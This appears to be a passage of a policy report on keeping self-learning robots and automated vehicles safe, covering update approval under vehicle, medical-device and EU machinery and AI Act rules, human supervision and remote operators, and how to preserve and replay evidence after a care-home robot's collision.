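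**No loss of protected safety skills.** The protected set described earlier becomes a condition on every update:

score(k, new version) ≥ score(k, approved version), for every protected skill k

Applying the rule takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that an emergency stop fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and they have to repeat the test for each update that could affect the stop. Nguyen and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can prove that a physical robot's self-improvement never makes it worse. They argue that requiring such a proof before every change is impractical, so developers have to keep measuring throughout the robot's life.

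Someone has to confirm that the robot is still pursuing what its operator and users want, especially if the system writes its own rewards. Robots can already learn people's preferences by showing them two possible movements and asking them to choose, and some systems pick the pair whose answer will be most informative. Each answer supplies at most one bit of information, so a few questions can't cover everything the robot does. Care home staff would probably have objected to a clip of the robot passing at 0.3 m, but the system would first have had to identify distance as something to ask about.

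The **human pause and rollback** layer lets people stop the learning, restore a version known to be good and protect essential parts from any change. It is the only one of the five layers that still works after an update has taken effect. Restoring old software is routine in computing, but on a robot the old version may no longer match the hardware. Nguyen and colleagues suggest automating part of this layer with something like ShieldAgent, which turns written safety policies into rules and checks another software agent's actions against them. ShieldAgent missed about one violation in ten (90.1% recall), and nobody has yet adapted it to check proposed updates to a humanoid.

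If a bad update gets through all five layers, a robot can still limit the damage. SafeFall predicts when a humanoid robot can no longer avoid falling and switches it to movements that spread the impact. It was tested on a full-size robot pulled over with ropes at 3 m/s. It protects the robot's vulnerable parts, but a person in the robot's path would need separate protection.

### Vehicles: approve each version

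Road vehicles already have an approval procedure for changes after sale, and it follows the freeze-and-approve model. Under the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), a carmaker first needs a certificate for its system of managing software updates. For each update, it must then check whether the approval documents need new entries, whether earlier test results still cover the vehicle, and whether any changed function affects the approval. It must also record the update's purpose, the systems affected and confirmation that the update passed its tests. Slides from the carmaker Stellantis (Zastrow, 2021) show how identification numbers link the installed software to the separate regulations it must satisfy.

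This procedure works well for fleet learning but poorly for on-device learning. The UN (2021) defines a software update as a package that upgrades software to a new version. A car that adjusts its own parameters overnight receives no package, so it is unclear whether the definition covers the change.

The UN working party on automated vehicles has known about this problem for years. In the 2021 debate on Russia's paper, the CLEPA expert said regulators still had to address continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to the fleet. Krid (2021), presenting the position of the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, wanted to ban self-learning functions during operation. She also wanted inspectors to be able to test throughout a car's life whether it was running valid AI software.

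According to UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the expert from OICA, the international carmakers' association, agreed that any new AI version that affects a vehicle's approval must itself be approved before release. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, wanted developers to freeze and test such software first. A year later, in the discussion of CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), the OICA expert argued that existing rules still worked for machine learning as carmakers then used it. The agreement was easy to reach because it did not change how carmakers already released software.

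UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) turned this view into guidance. Updates that come from AI functions should not "significantly modify" certified functions unless certification resumes. The guidance sets no figure for "significantly", which leaves open the hardest case, where small changes add up. For example, the gap a car keeps from cyclists may change little on any one night but a lot over a year.

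Approval authorities also lack a common method for judging what carmakers submit. In the discussion of *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024), a paper from the UK's Department for Transport (DfT), the British representative pointed out that several vehicle regulations require a functional safety assessment, but no UN framework existed for assessing AI in a safety-critical system. The US representative warned that a full framework would be premature. A UN working group has since drafted a reference document. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that the April 2026 draft covers risks at stages from specification to monitoring in use and notes that current rules may need review to cover AI testing and updates.

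### Driverless systems: argue that the risk is reasonable

The newest vehicle rules move away from fixed tests. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One text, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26), extends the approach to countries with other systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

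Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that belong to the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts centre on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft GTR, says the manufacturer must support this case by running a safety management system for the vehicle's whole life, defining the roads and weather in which the system may drive, combining simulation with track and road tests, and reporting safety-relevant events after release. The draft sets general requirements, such as that the system's driving must not cause a collision, but no numerical performance threshold.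 UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) also says the two drafts rely more on management, argument and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

A safety case can suit a learning system better than a single test, because the manufacturer can include evidence about how it trains, checks and withdraws updates. But it also makes the limits of approval less clear, because without a numerical threshold, a manufacturer and an authority can disagree about when an update has changed the vehicle so much that the original safety case no longer holds. UNECE's *ADS*, a draft guide to the new rules, lists system updates and thresholds among the work left for after June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

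GTR 26 does not change US law by itself. Each participating country is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a request for comments from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. A country that finds it cannot do so gives written notice with its reasons. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations, but the safety case may still influence what US regulators expect from manufacturers.

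These vehicle rules don't cover the care home's robot, but they show that regulators are still cautious about on-device learning, even in products they have approved and inspected for decades.

### Medical devices: approve the plan

The FDA has gone further towards approving changes in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer may make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. The US Congress gave this process an express legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

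The guidance recommends that the plan have three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. In an impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including how changes may affect one another. The plan has to keep the device within its intended use, so a manufacturer can't use it to turn a tool for detecting one disease into a tool for detecting another.

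The guidance also recommends stating whether updates will happen automatically and whether they will be the same on every device or differ from place to place. The FDA has therefore left room for something close to on-device learning, which the motoring organisations wanted to ban from cars. There was little experience with such learning when the guidance appeared, because all AI medical devices on the US market were still locked in December 2024.

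The same kind of plan would suit a delivery robot, although it isn't normally a medical device. The manufacturer could list route changes as permitted, require thirty passes by a test dummy in the building after each update, and restore the previous version if the average distance fell below half a metre. The 0.3 m version would then have failed its first test. The weakness is that the regulator sees the plan but not the results. A manufacturer under commercial pressure may choose easy tests or interpret a borderline result generously, and the regulator might learn of it only after an injury.

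### EU machinery: limits on self-evolving behaviour

The Machinery Regulation, which covers the care home's robot, relies mainly on fixed limits. Its safety requirements, in Annex III, address control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying degrees of autonomy. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The annex also requires records of safety-related decisions.

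Another rule is even more relevant to the accident. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during the learning phase. The risk assessment must also cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee as part of the machine's intended evolution. If the manufacturer defined half a metre as a safety limit before the first sale, learning should never have been able to shorten it. If it treated the distance as a matter of comfort or efficiency, the rule protects visitors much less.

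For some learning systems, the manufacturer can't assess compliance alone. Part A of Annex I covers safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. An independent body must examine the type, the manufacturer's full quality system or the individual unit. The European Union reserves Part A for categories with a serious potential risk and at least one further problem, such as missing technical standards or uncertain methods of risk assessment for a new technology. Both problems also make the independent body's work harder. Nguyen and colleagues point out that current robot standards are written for behaviour that is fixed and certified before use, and include no clear way to recertify a robot that has changed.

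The duty applies only to learned systems that ensure a safety function. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. If the robot's learned model is what keeps it away from people, the independent assessment probably applies. If a separate, locked scanner stops the robot in time whatever the model does, the manufacturer can argue that the model ensures no safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to separate learning from protection, provided that the scanner can protect people on its own.

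The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so AI practitioners and lawyers disagree about whether the term covers a model that stops learning before sale. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it does. On this reading, the risk comes from learned behaviour that is hard to predict, whether or not the learning continues. An ordinary neural network that detects people near a machine would need independent assessment if it ensured a safety function.

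The wording offers considerable support for the opposing view. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes something that changes itself, and the references to a learning phase and an intended evolution suggest change after sale. Intertek also sells assessment services, so it would benefit from the broad reading. Its safety argument still has some merit, because a frozen network can fail in ways nobody predicted. Until the European Commission or a court settles the point, a cautious manufacturer would treat a frozen safety model as covered. The care home's robot learns from its own runs, so it counts as self-evolving on either reading.

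Planned learning has another legal advantage for manufacturers. Under the EU definition, a change is a substantial modification only if it was not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer, creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and requires certain new protective measures. Learning that stays within the manufacturer's plan therefore doesn't turn the robot into a new machine that needs a fresh assessment. Describing the plan broadly enough to cover almost any change would also widen the range of hazards that the risk assessment has to address. The term "substantial modification" has a separate role in product liability.

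### The AI Act and its 2026 amendment

The AI Act combines advance approval of changes with a duty to control the effects of learning. Under Article 43, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A system that continues to learn after sale does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation at the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's approach, although the Act does not require the same three-part plan.

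Article 15 deals with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will distort future inputs, and must take measures against any loops that remain. A delivery robot could easily enter such a loop if it passes people closely and they step aside. Its records would show that close passes cause no delay, so the next version would pass even closer. The records would be accurate, but they would reflect people's efforts to avoid the robot, and they would not include residents who cannot step aside quickly until the robot hit one of them.

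These rules will not apply directly to the care home's robot. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, following the political agreement in May that Ståhl and Romani describe. As agreed, the amendment removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, with replacement safeguards due by August 2028. It also delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

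Supporters of the change can point out that manufacturers would otherwise have had to satisfy two overlapping sets of rules for the same robot. But the change also leaves a gap of up to nineteen months after the Machinery Regulation starts to apply in January 2027. That regulation limits what a machine may learn, but it has no equivalent of Article 15's specific duty on feedback loops. A manufacturer that sells a learning robot in February 2027 must still assess the hazards of the robot's intended evolution, and a careful one would include the possibility that the robot will learn to come closer to people because they try to avoid it.

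## Supervising the device while it works

Approval before release did not stop the 0.3 m version, so the care home depended on whoever was supervising the robot. A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, intervene and bring the machine to a safe state.

A supervisor may have less than a second to act, or more than a week. A robot moving at 1 m/s crosses a 0.3 m gap in 0.3 seconds, too fast for anyone to press a button, so quick reactions would probably not have saved the visitor. But the supervisor had eight days to notice that the robot was passing people more closely and to take it out of service. A learning machine needs supervision over both timescales, but most of the research concerns emergencies that last seconds.

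### Staying attentive

People are bad at watching for rare events. Psychologists call the loss of attention during a long watch the vigilance decrement. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research, cites studies of automated driving in which drivers got worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. It also discusses the researcher Hancock's argument that the decline is largely a product of laboratories, where experimenters impose an artificial watch on people. But supervising a reliable robot imposes much the same watch, so his argument shouldn't reassure employers much.

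For *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in 2024. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch it constantly. One driver said he had fallen asleep on the highway for a few seconds. Another said that on long drives you could zone out and not even remember driving. The interviews suggest that people who know they have to watch can still fall asleep or stop paying attention. They don't show how common such lapses are, because the researchers recruited through social media and personal referrals, and 15 of the 17 were very heavy users.

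Supervision can become harder as a device learns to fail less often. In the 96-robot experiment, failures fell from 19 per 100 attempts to fewer than 3. Someone supervising those robots would see a failure about one-seventh as often, so they would have less practice at handling failures and more reason to look away, even though the remaining failures may be just as serious.

### Knowing what to expect

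Even an attentive supervisor may not understand what has gone wrong. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people who passively supervise automation that rarely fails have trouble finding the source of a failure and choosing the right response. Experience with a locked machine helps because its behavior stays the same, but that experience can mislead a supervisor after the machine is updated.

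*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem with updating software that helps people make decisions. Users learn where the software tends to be wrong. An update that contradicts what they have learned can hurt the combined results of user and software, even if it makes the software more accurate overall. In tests on three high-stakes domains, standard training methods did not produce updates compatible with users' experience. The paper proposes training the software with a penalty for errors that the previous version did not make.

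The same thing could happen with a robot. Suppose a delivery robot fails ten times a month, always at the lift, where staff know to watch it. An update cuts the failures to five a month, but they now happen in the dining room, where nobody is watching. The residents may be in more danger than before, even though the robot fails less often.

One of the Tesla drivers told Mukherjee and colleagues that after each software update he had to relearn what the car could do and build up his trust in it again. Another said that at intersections he had driven through a hundred times, the car nearly always behaved the same way and then suddenly did something else. The researchers stopped at 17 interviews partly because new software would have made later accounts hard to compare with earlier ones.

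*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested whether people can tell when an update has made a machine worse. The study used 280 online participants and a simple computer game in which an agent moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected its moves, and the system switched to whichever available version best matched their corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose one. The experimenters had told them that updates could improve or degrade performance.

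Participants' ability to spot a harmful update depended heavily on which board they watched. When an update was harmful overall, those who watched both versions on the board they had just corrected chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Those who watched a board on which the two versions' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Yet participants who saw the familiar board gave higher ratings for how well the demonstration showed the effect of their feedback. The demonstration people find most informative may therefore be a poor choice for catching harmful updates.

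A manufacturer could use this finding by showing care home staff a short film of the old and new versions passing a person in a corridor. But the experimenters knew the correct score for every board and used those scores to pick the most revealing board. If the robot's own score counts only punctual deliveries, software that uses it to choose films won't favor the corridor scene. Someone must first decide that passing distance matters, as with the tests before release.

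*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) recommends long-term trials in which a vehicle's abilities change and researchers measure whether drivers recognise its new limits. It also recommends keeping software versions traceable, so that researchers can link a decline in drivers' readiness to a particular update.

### Taking over in time

At 100 km/h a car covers 27.8 metres a second. If the driver needs 2.5 seconds to take over, the car travels about 69 metres before the driver deliberately steers or brakes.

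*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers, in which a driver takes control back from an automated car. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 19 to 550 metres in those times. Most drivers respond fairly quickly, but some take far longer, so a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for many.

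Drivers also respond more slowly in dense traffic. In one of the experiments reviewed, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added much less time than the traffic did.

Researchers often give drivers seven seconds between the warning and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers given that much time still understand the situation poorly, and that seven seconds may be too short for most drivers in real conditions. They propose that the car predict how long the particular driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended warnings left an average of 6.00 seconds after a takeover of 2.65 seconds. A car at 100 km/h would travel about 240 metres in that total time. Warning drivers much earlier doesn't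 solve the problem either, because they may take the warning for a false alarm.

Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, tested what drivers do when they have slightly more than seven seconds to respond. They analysed data from 113 people who read a scrolling text for about six minutes while a simulated car drove itself at 110 km/h. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stationary vehicle eight seconds away. Two faster cars were approaching from behind in the other lane, and the first was in the driver's blind spot three seconds after the warning.

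Fifty of the 113 drivers hit another vehicle, usually that first fast car. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed sharply and let both fast cars pass, while 22 merged between them. The successful drivers also recalled the surrounding traffic somewhat better afterwards. Most crashes seem to have come from misjudging the traffic rather than failing to respond. The researchers had chosen a scenario in which 59% of drivers crashed in an earlier study, so the 44% collision rate is a poor guide to ordinary motorways. The result does show that eight seconds can be too short for a licensed driver with a working car and an unmistakable warning to avoid a collision.

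### One person, many machines

A supervisor can also work remotely and divide their attention among dozens of machines. Koopman argues in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that robotaxis will need human help for the foreseeable future, because even a safe one will sometimes meet a situation it can't handle and be stranded mid-journey.

Suppose one person looks after 40 machines. Each sends a request for help once every two hours on average, and a request takes two minutes to resolve. Requests then arrive at λ = 20 an hour, and the person can handle μ = 30 an hour.

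share of time busy = λ/μ = 20/30 = two thirds

average wait = (λ/μ) / (μ − λ) = (2/3) / 10 hours = 4 minutes

This is the simplest standard queueing model. It assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that their lengths vary randomly around two minutes (most are short and a few are long), and that the person takes them in order and never tires or takes a break. Under these assumptions, about one request in eight waits more than ten minutes.

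Filling the spare third of the person's time with more machines makes waits much longer. The average wait is 10 minutes with 50 machines and 22 minutes with 55, and with 60 the queue grows without limit. If two people jointly look after 80 machines, each has the same workload as one person with 40, but the average wait falls to 1.6 minutes.

A fleet update can suddenly change these figures. If the new version makes each of the 40 machines request help every 96 minutes instead of every two hours, the average wait rises from 4 minutes to 10. If each machine requests help every hour, one person can't keep up.

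The weakest assumption is that requests for help arrive independently. KrASIA's *China's robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025, when Pony.ai's cars pulled over and a remote worker spent several hours checking vehicles and calming passengers. On 31 March 2026, nearly 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stalled in Wuhan, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese robotaxi firms race to cut costs* (2026). If 40 machines need help at once and each takes two minutes, the last one waits 78 minutes for a single supervisor. Even ten supervisors would need 20 minutes to handle 100 cars at that rate.

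### What the operators disclose

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and their answers help show how close real services are to these limits. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) compares the replies and adds figures from follow-up correspondence.

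| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay | Working time disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre | 100–140 ms on average, 500 ms at worst | Under 8 hours, with a 10-minute break every 75 minutes |
| Motional | Suggest or approve a path | 300 ms to the staff, 80 ms back | Not disclosed |
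| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | Not disclosed |
| Tesla | Advise; as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | Not disclosed | About 7.5 hours of active work, two 15-minute breaks and lunch |
| Waymo | Advise | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Shifts of about 9 hours; breaks when tired |
| Zoox | Advise | 333 ms at worst | "Regular breaks", no hours given |

All seven refused to disclose how often their staff help the vehicles, which is the number that matters most for the queue. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles each. That is close to the example of 40, but nobody outside the company can work out how busy the workers are without knowing how often the vehicles request help. Waymo says in its letter that its staff don't continuously watch the cars, each exchange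 typically lasts seconds, and the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. If so, the load may be light. By June the fleet had grown to 3,500 vehicles, according to Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026), which would mean 50 vehicles per worker if there were still 70 workers on duty.

Markey's office is troubled by the delays, especially for Waymo's staff in the Philippines, but the concern seems overstated when staff are only advising the car. A person needs several seconds to read the scene, so an extra tenth of a second matters little, provided that the car checks its surroundings again before acting. Delay matters much more for remote driving. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla, whose staff may drive a car remotely, gave no figure for its delays, but it does require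 the car to be stationary when remote driving begins and checks the connection first.

A more serious problem is that the car may not reject bad advice, although all seven companies assured the senator that it would. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

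In a learning fleet, bad advice could also affect later trips. Motional writes in its letter that paths reviewed by its remote staff can become training data, which spreads what one car has learned to the rest of the fleet. This may be why the company needs help less often with some problems. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. But a tired worker's wrong answer could spread the same way unless someone checks the records before training.

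### When stopping is dangerous

The last step is to bring the machine to a safe state. For a robot arm behind a fence, this usually means switching it off. A humanoid robot, however, stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Without power it falls, possibly onto the person the supervisor was trying to protect. A robot that is helping a resident out of bed also can't simply let go. Such machines need a controlled stop, in which they put down what they are holding and move into a stable position before the power goes off.

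Robots rarely use this routine, so further learning could weaken it without anyone noticing, unless the manufacturer keeps it outside the part of the software that learns.

A car that stops in a lane blocks traffic and can be a hazard, like the stationary vehicle in a motorway lane that served as the obstacle in Schnebelen and colleagues' experiment. The robotaxi companies design their vehicles to pull over or stop if they lose contact with remote staff. Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can reach a safe place without help. If a Waymo car has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to move off the road at 2 mph, although by February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training. Tesla gives a similar reason for allowing remote driving.

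The care home's delivery robot is an easier case because it can stop without falling over, but it shouldn't stop in front of a fire door or where a resident with poor eyesight will walk into it.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the AI Act contains the EU's most detailed description of supervision, although it does not apply directly to the care home's robot. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, supervisors must be able to

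- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the organisation using the system must assign supervision to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not limit how many machines one person may supervise or set a minimum warning time.

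The Machinery Regulation covers the robot. Where relevant, Annex III requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function through which a person receives information remotely. The person may only stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position and state. The information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and warn of dangerous situations that require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the function is active. The annex also requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, so it cannot simply cut the power to a humanoid that would then fall on someone.

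These design duties oblige the manufacturer to supply a screen and a warning, but they don't ensure that anyone at the care home watches the screen. The European Union lets member states set their own requirements for protecting people while machinery is in use. The regulation also excludes most motor vehicles, so robotaxis generally fall under other rules.

The supervisory function would probably have revealed the change to 0.3 m only if the manufacturer had classed a short passing distance as dangerous. Otherwise, the screen could have shown a robot working normally for all eight days.

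### Do supervision duties protect anyone?

Critics argue that such duties can do harm by creating the illusion of control described earlier. Mukherjee and colleagues raise a similar objection about partly automated cars, whose drivers are held responsible for the car's behaviour without stable information, training or control. They also cite interviews with 26 safety drivers, who sit in self-driving cars during testing and had learned to brake, steer or take over early to compensate for the software's faults. These workarounds can prevent accidents, but they can also hide the faults from manufacturers and regulators. A care home employee who always steps between the robot and the residents would have the same effect.

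Article 14's reference to automation bias illustrates the problem. In Solomon and colleagues' experiment, awareness alone did not protect participants who saw the familiar board. They chose wrongly in most of the harmful cases despite the warning.

The same experiment also supports keeping supervisors and equipping them better, since a different demonstration raised the share of correct choices by about 31 percentage points. Schnebelen and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which drivers took over better when they had ample time and previous training. In another study they cite, however, practice made drivers respond faster but did not improve where they looked. The queue calculation suggests that sharing requests among several people can more than halve the wait without anyone working harder.

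The critics are right about duties that only name a responsible person. Whether a better-equipped supervisor is effective is something an employer can measure. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a test for software that could be adapted to machines. An examiner plants known faults, counts how many the checker misses, and compares this with the share of the system's own faults that the checker misses:

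ratio = miss rate on the system's own faults / miss rate on planted faults

A ratio well above 1 means that the supervisor misses the same kinds of faults as the system. If a supervisor misses 10% of planted faults but 50% of the robot's own, the ratio is 5, and the test with planted faults has made the supervisor look better than it is. Ghanem also wants to narrow people's role to deciding what the system should do, taking responsibility for it and keeping the power to halt it, while independent tools take over much of the checking.

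Without telling the staff, the manufacturer could set the care home's robot to pass a test dummy at 0.3 m and see whether anyone reports it. If nobody does within a week, the home needs a separate sensor that measures the distance and raises an alarm, because telling staff to watch the robot more carefully is unlikely to be enough.

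## Preserving and reading the evidence after an accident

On the evening after the collision, the care home's robot still holds the version that hit the visitor. If it keeps learning, the next update may overwrite that version, and nobody will be able to test it again. An investigator should therefore work in this order:

1. Stop further learning.
2. Copy the robot's current state.
3. Secure the records that the manufacturer and the operator hold.
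4. Identify the exact version that was running.
5. Rebuild the timeline.
6. Replay the event with that version and with earlier ones.

Stopping, copying and securing can't wait. The analysis can take months.

### Why ordinary crash data are not enough

Many cars have an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a project for the UK government, notes that these recorders typically store data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may therefore leave no record.

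The recording is also short. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an engineering body's recommended practice for self-driving cars, advised storing the five seconds before a crash, as ordinary crash recorders do. It found no evidence that a longer recording would change the outcome of any crash analysis.

That reasoning works for a locked car, because five seconds of data can show what the car did, and an investigator can test another car with the same software to find out why. Five seconds of data from the care home's robot would show it passing the visitor at 0.3 m, but not the change that produced this distance, which happened eight days earlier. Testing another robot of the same model would not replace the missing data, because that robot has learned in a different building.

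### Stopping the learning and copying the state

After an accident, it is safer to take the robot out of service and switch off its learning and automatic updates than to cut its power. Recent images and a half-finished update may exist only in working memory, which loses its contents without power, and the robot may install a waiting update when it restarts. The manufacturer also has to stop its own servers from deleting data. Some training systems keep only recent successful runs, so the record of the collision could be among the first data deleted.

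Other robots may be running the same dangerous version. Once a copy of that version exists, the manufacturer can restore an earlier one on those robots without destroying evidence.

The copy should include all five parts of the robot's state that Nguyen and colleagues list: policy, perception, memory, workflow and body. They warn that the parts depend on each other, so a new skill in memory may also require a change in the control policy. An investigator who combined June's policy with July's memory would be testing a combination the robot never had. The copy should also include the settings of the learning procedure and any update still in preparation.

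Old versions of a device's model take up far less space than its camera recordings, so storage is a weak reason for not keeping them. A model with 3 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 6 gigabytes, so 16 versions would fit on a 100-gigabyte drive. Nguyen and colleagues find that robots increasingly store what they learn after sale in small, reversible modules. In that case, the manufacturer can keep one copy of the main model and a much smaller file for each update.

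Often only the manufacturer has the tools to copy the robot's software, and it may have to pay for the damage, so an independent expert should watch the copying and keep a sealed duplicate. The expert can also compute a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Someone should measure the robot's brakes, wheels and sensors before anyone repairs it, because the copy contains only the software's description of those parts.

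### The records and the questions they answer

The robot holds only part of the evidence. The manufacturer may have earlier versions, test results and training data. The care home has staff rotas, complaints, repair bills and perhaps security camera footage, though many camera systems overwrite their footage within days.

| Record | Question it answers | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | Which version was running at the moment of contact? | Robot, manufacturer |
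| Parameters | How does that version behave when someone tests it again? | Robot; manufacturer, if it archives them |
| Update history | When did the behaviour change, and who or what approved the change? | Manufacturer, robot |
| Training data | Which experiences led to the change? | Manufacturer or model supplier; robot, if it learns alone |
| Sensor data | What could the robot detect, and when? | Robot |
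| Commands | What movement did the software order, and did the motors carry it out? | Robot |
| Interventions | Did anyone stop, correct, repair or teach the robot? | Operator, robot |

The model name may not identify the version that was running, so investigators can compare the checksum of the robot's parameters with the checksums in the manufacturer's archive. If none match, either the robot has changed its parameters by learning or someone has altered them, and the copy taken from the robot may be the only one.

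### Rebuilding the timeline

An investigator needs one timeline of the months since the sale and another of the last few seconds before the accident. The longer one should show updates, repairs, complaints and changes in the building together. If staff first complained about close passes the morning after an update, the update is an obvious possible cause, but it probably isn't the whole explanation if the complaints began a week before it.

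Investigators need the clocks on different recordings to agree when they reconstruct the last few seconds before an accident. If a robot is moving at 1 m/s, a two-second difference between its clock and the security camera's creates a two-metre error in its position. Investigators can align the recordings using an event that appears in both, such as a door opening, and then compare the software's commands with the robot's movements. If the software commanded hard braking 0.8 seconds before contact and the wheels barely slowed, investigators should check the brakes before the learned model.

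*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and model versions miss many failures in how people and AI systems work together, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody carried out. In the care home, an investigator would also want to know who was supervising the robot, what the screen showed and whether that person had the authority to take the robot out of service.

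### Replaying the event

Investigators start a replay by checking the evidence. They feed the recorded sensor data into the preserved version of the software and see whether it issues roughly the same commands as it did on the day of the accident. If it doesn't, the copy is incomplete, the recording is faulty or the software behaves partly at random.

Testing an earlier version is harder. Once that version steers differently, the recorded images no longer show what its cameras would have seen, so investigators need a simulator for the rest of the run. They also have to decide how the person would have moved. A visitor who stepped back when the robot came within 0.3 m might have stood still if it had stayed 0.5 m away.

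Missing sensor data can hide the decisive moment of an accident. A robot that moves at 1 m/s and stores two images a second travels half a metre between images, so the images may not settle a dispute over a smaller distance.

Investigators can learn almost nothing from a single replay, because many learned models choose partly at random among possible movements, and small differences in processing time can also affect the result. They have to run each version many times and compare how often contact occurs.

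An inaccurate simulator can produce a precise but wrong answer, and more runs will not correct it. Sidley notes that the 2026 UN draft on driving systems requires simulation tools to be credible and their limitations to be understood. Investigators could first simulate ordinary runs from the week of the accident and compare them with the real ones. If the simulated robot passes people at 0.4 m where the real one passed at 0.3 m, the simulator's contact counts are weak evidence.

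Several updates can also cause an accident together. Suppose one update made a robot take corners more tightly, another made it brake later, and engineers could install each separately. They replay the accident 100 times with each combination, and the robot makes contact once with neither update, three times with only the first, four times with only the second and 40 times with both. An investigator who tested the updates only one at a time might conclude that neither contributed to the accident.

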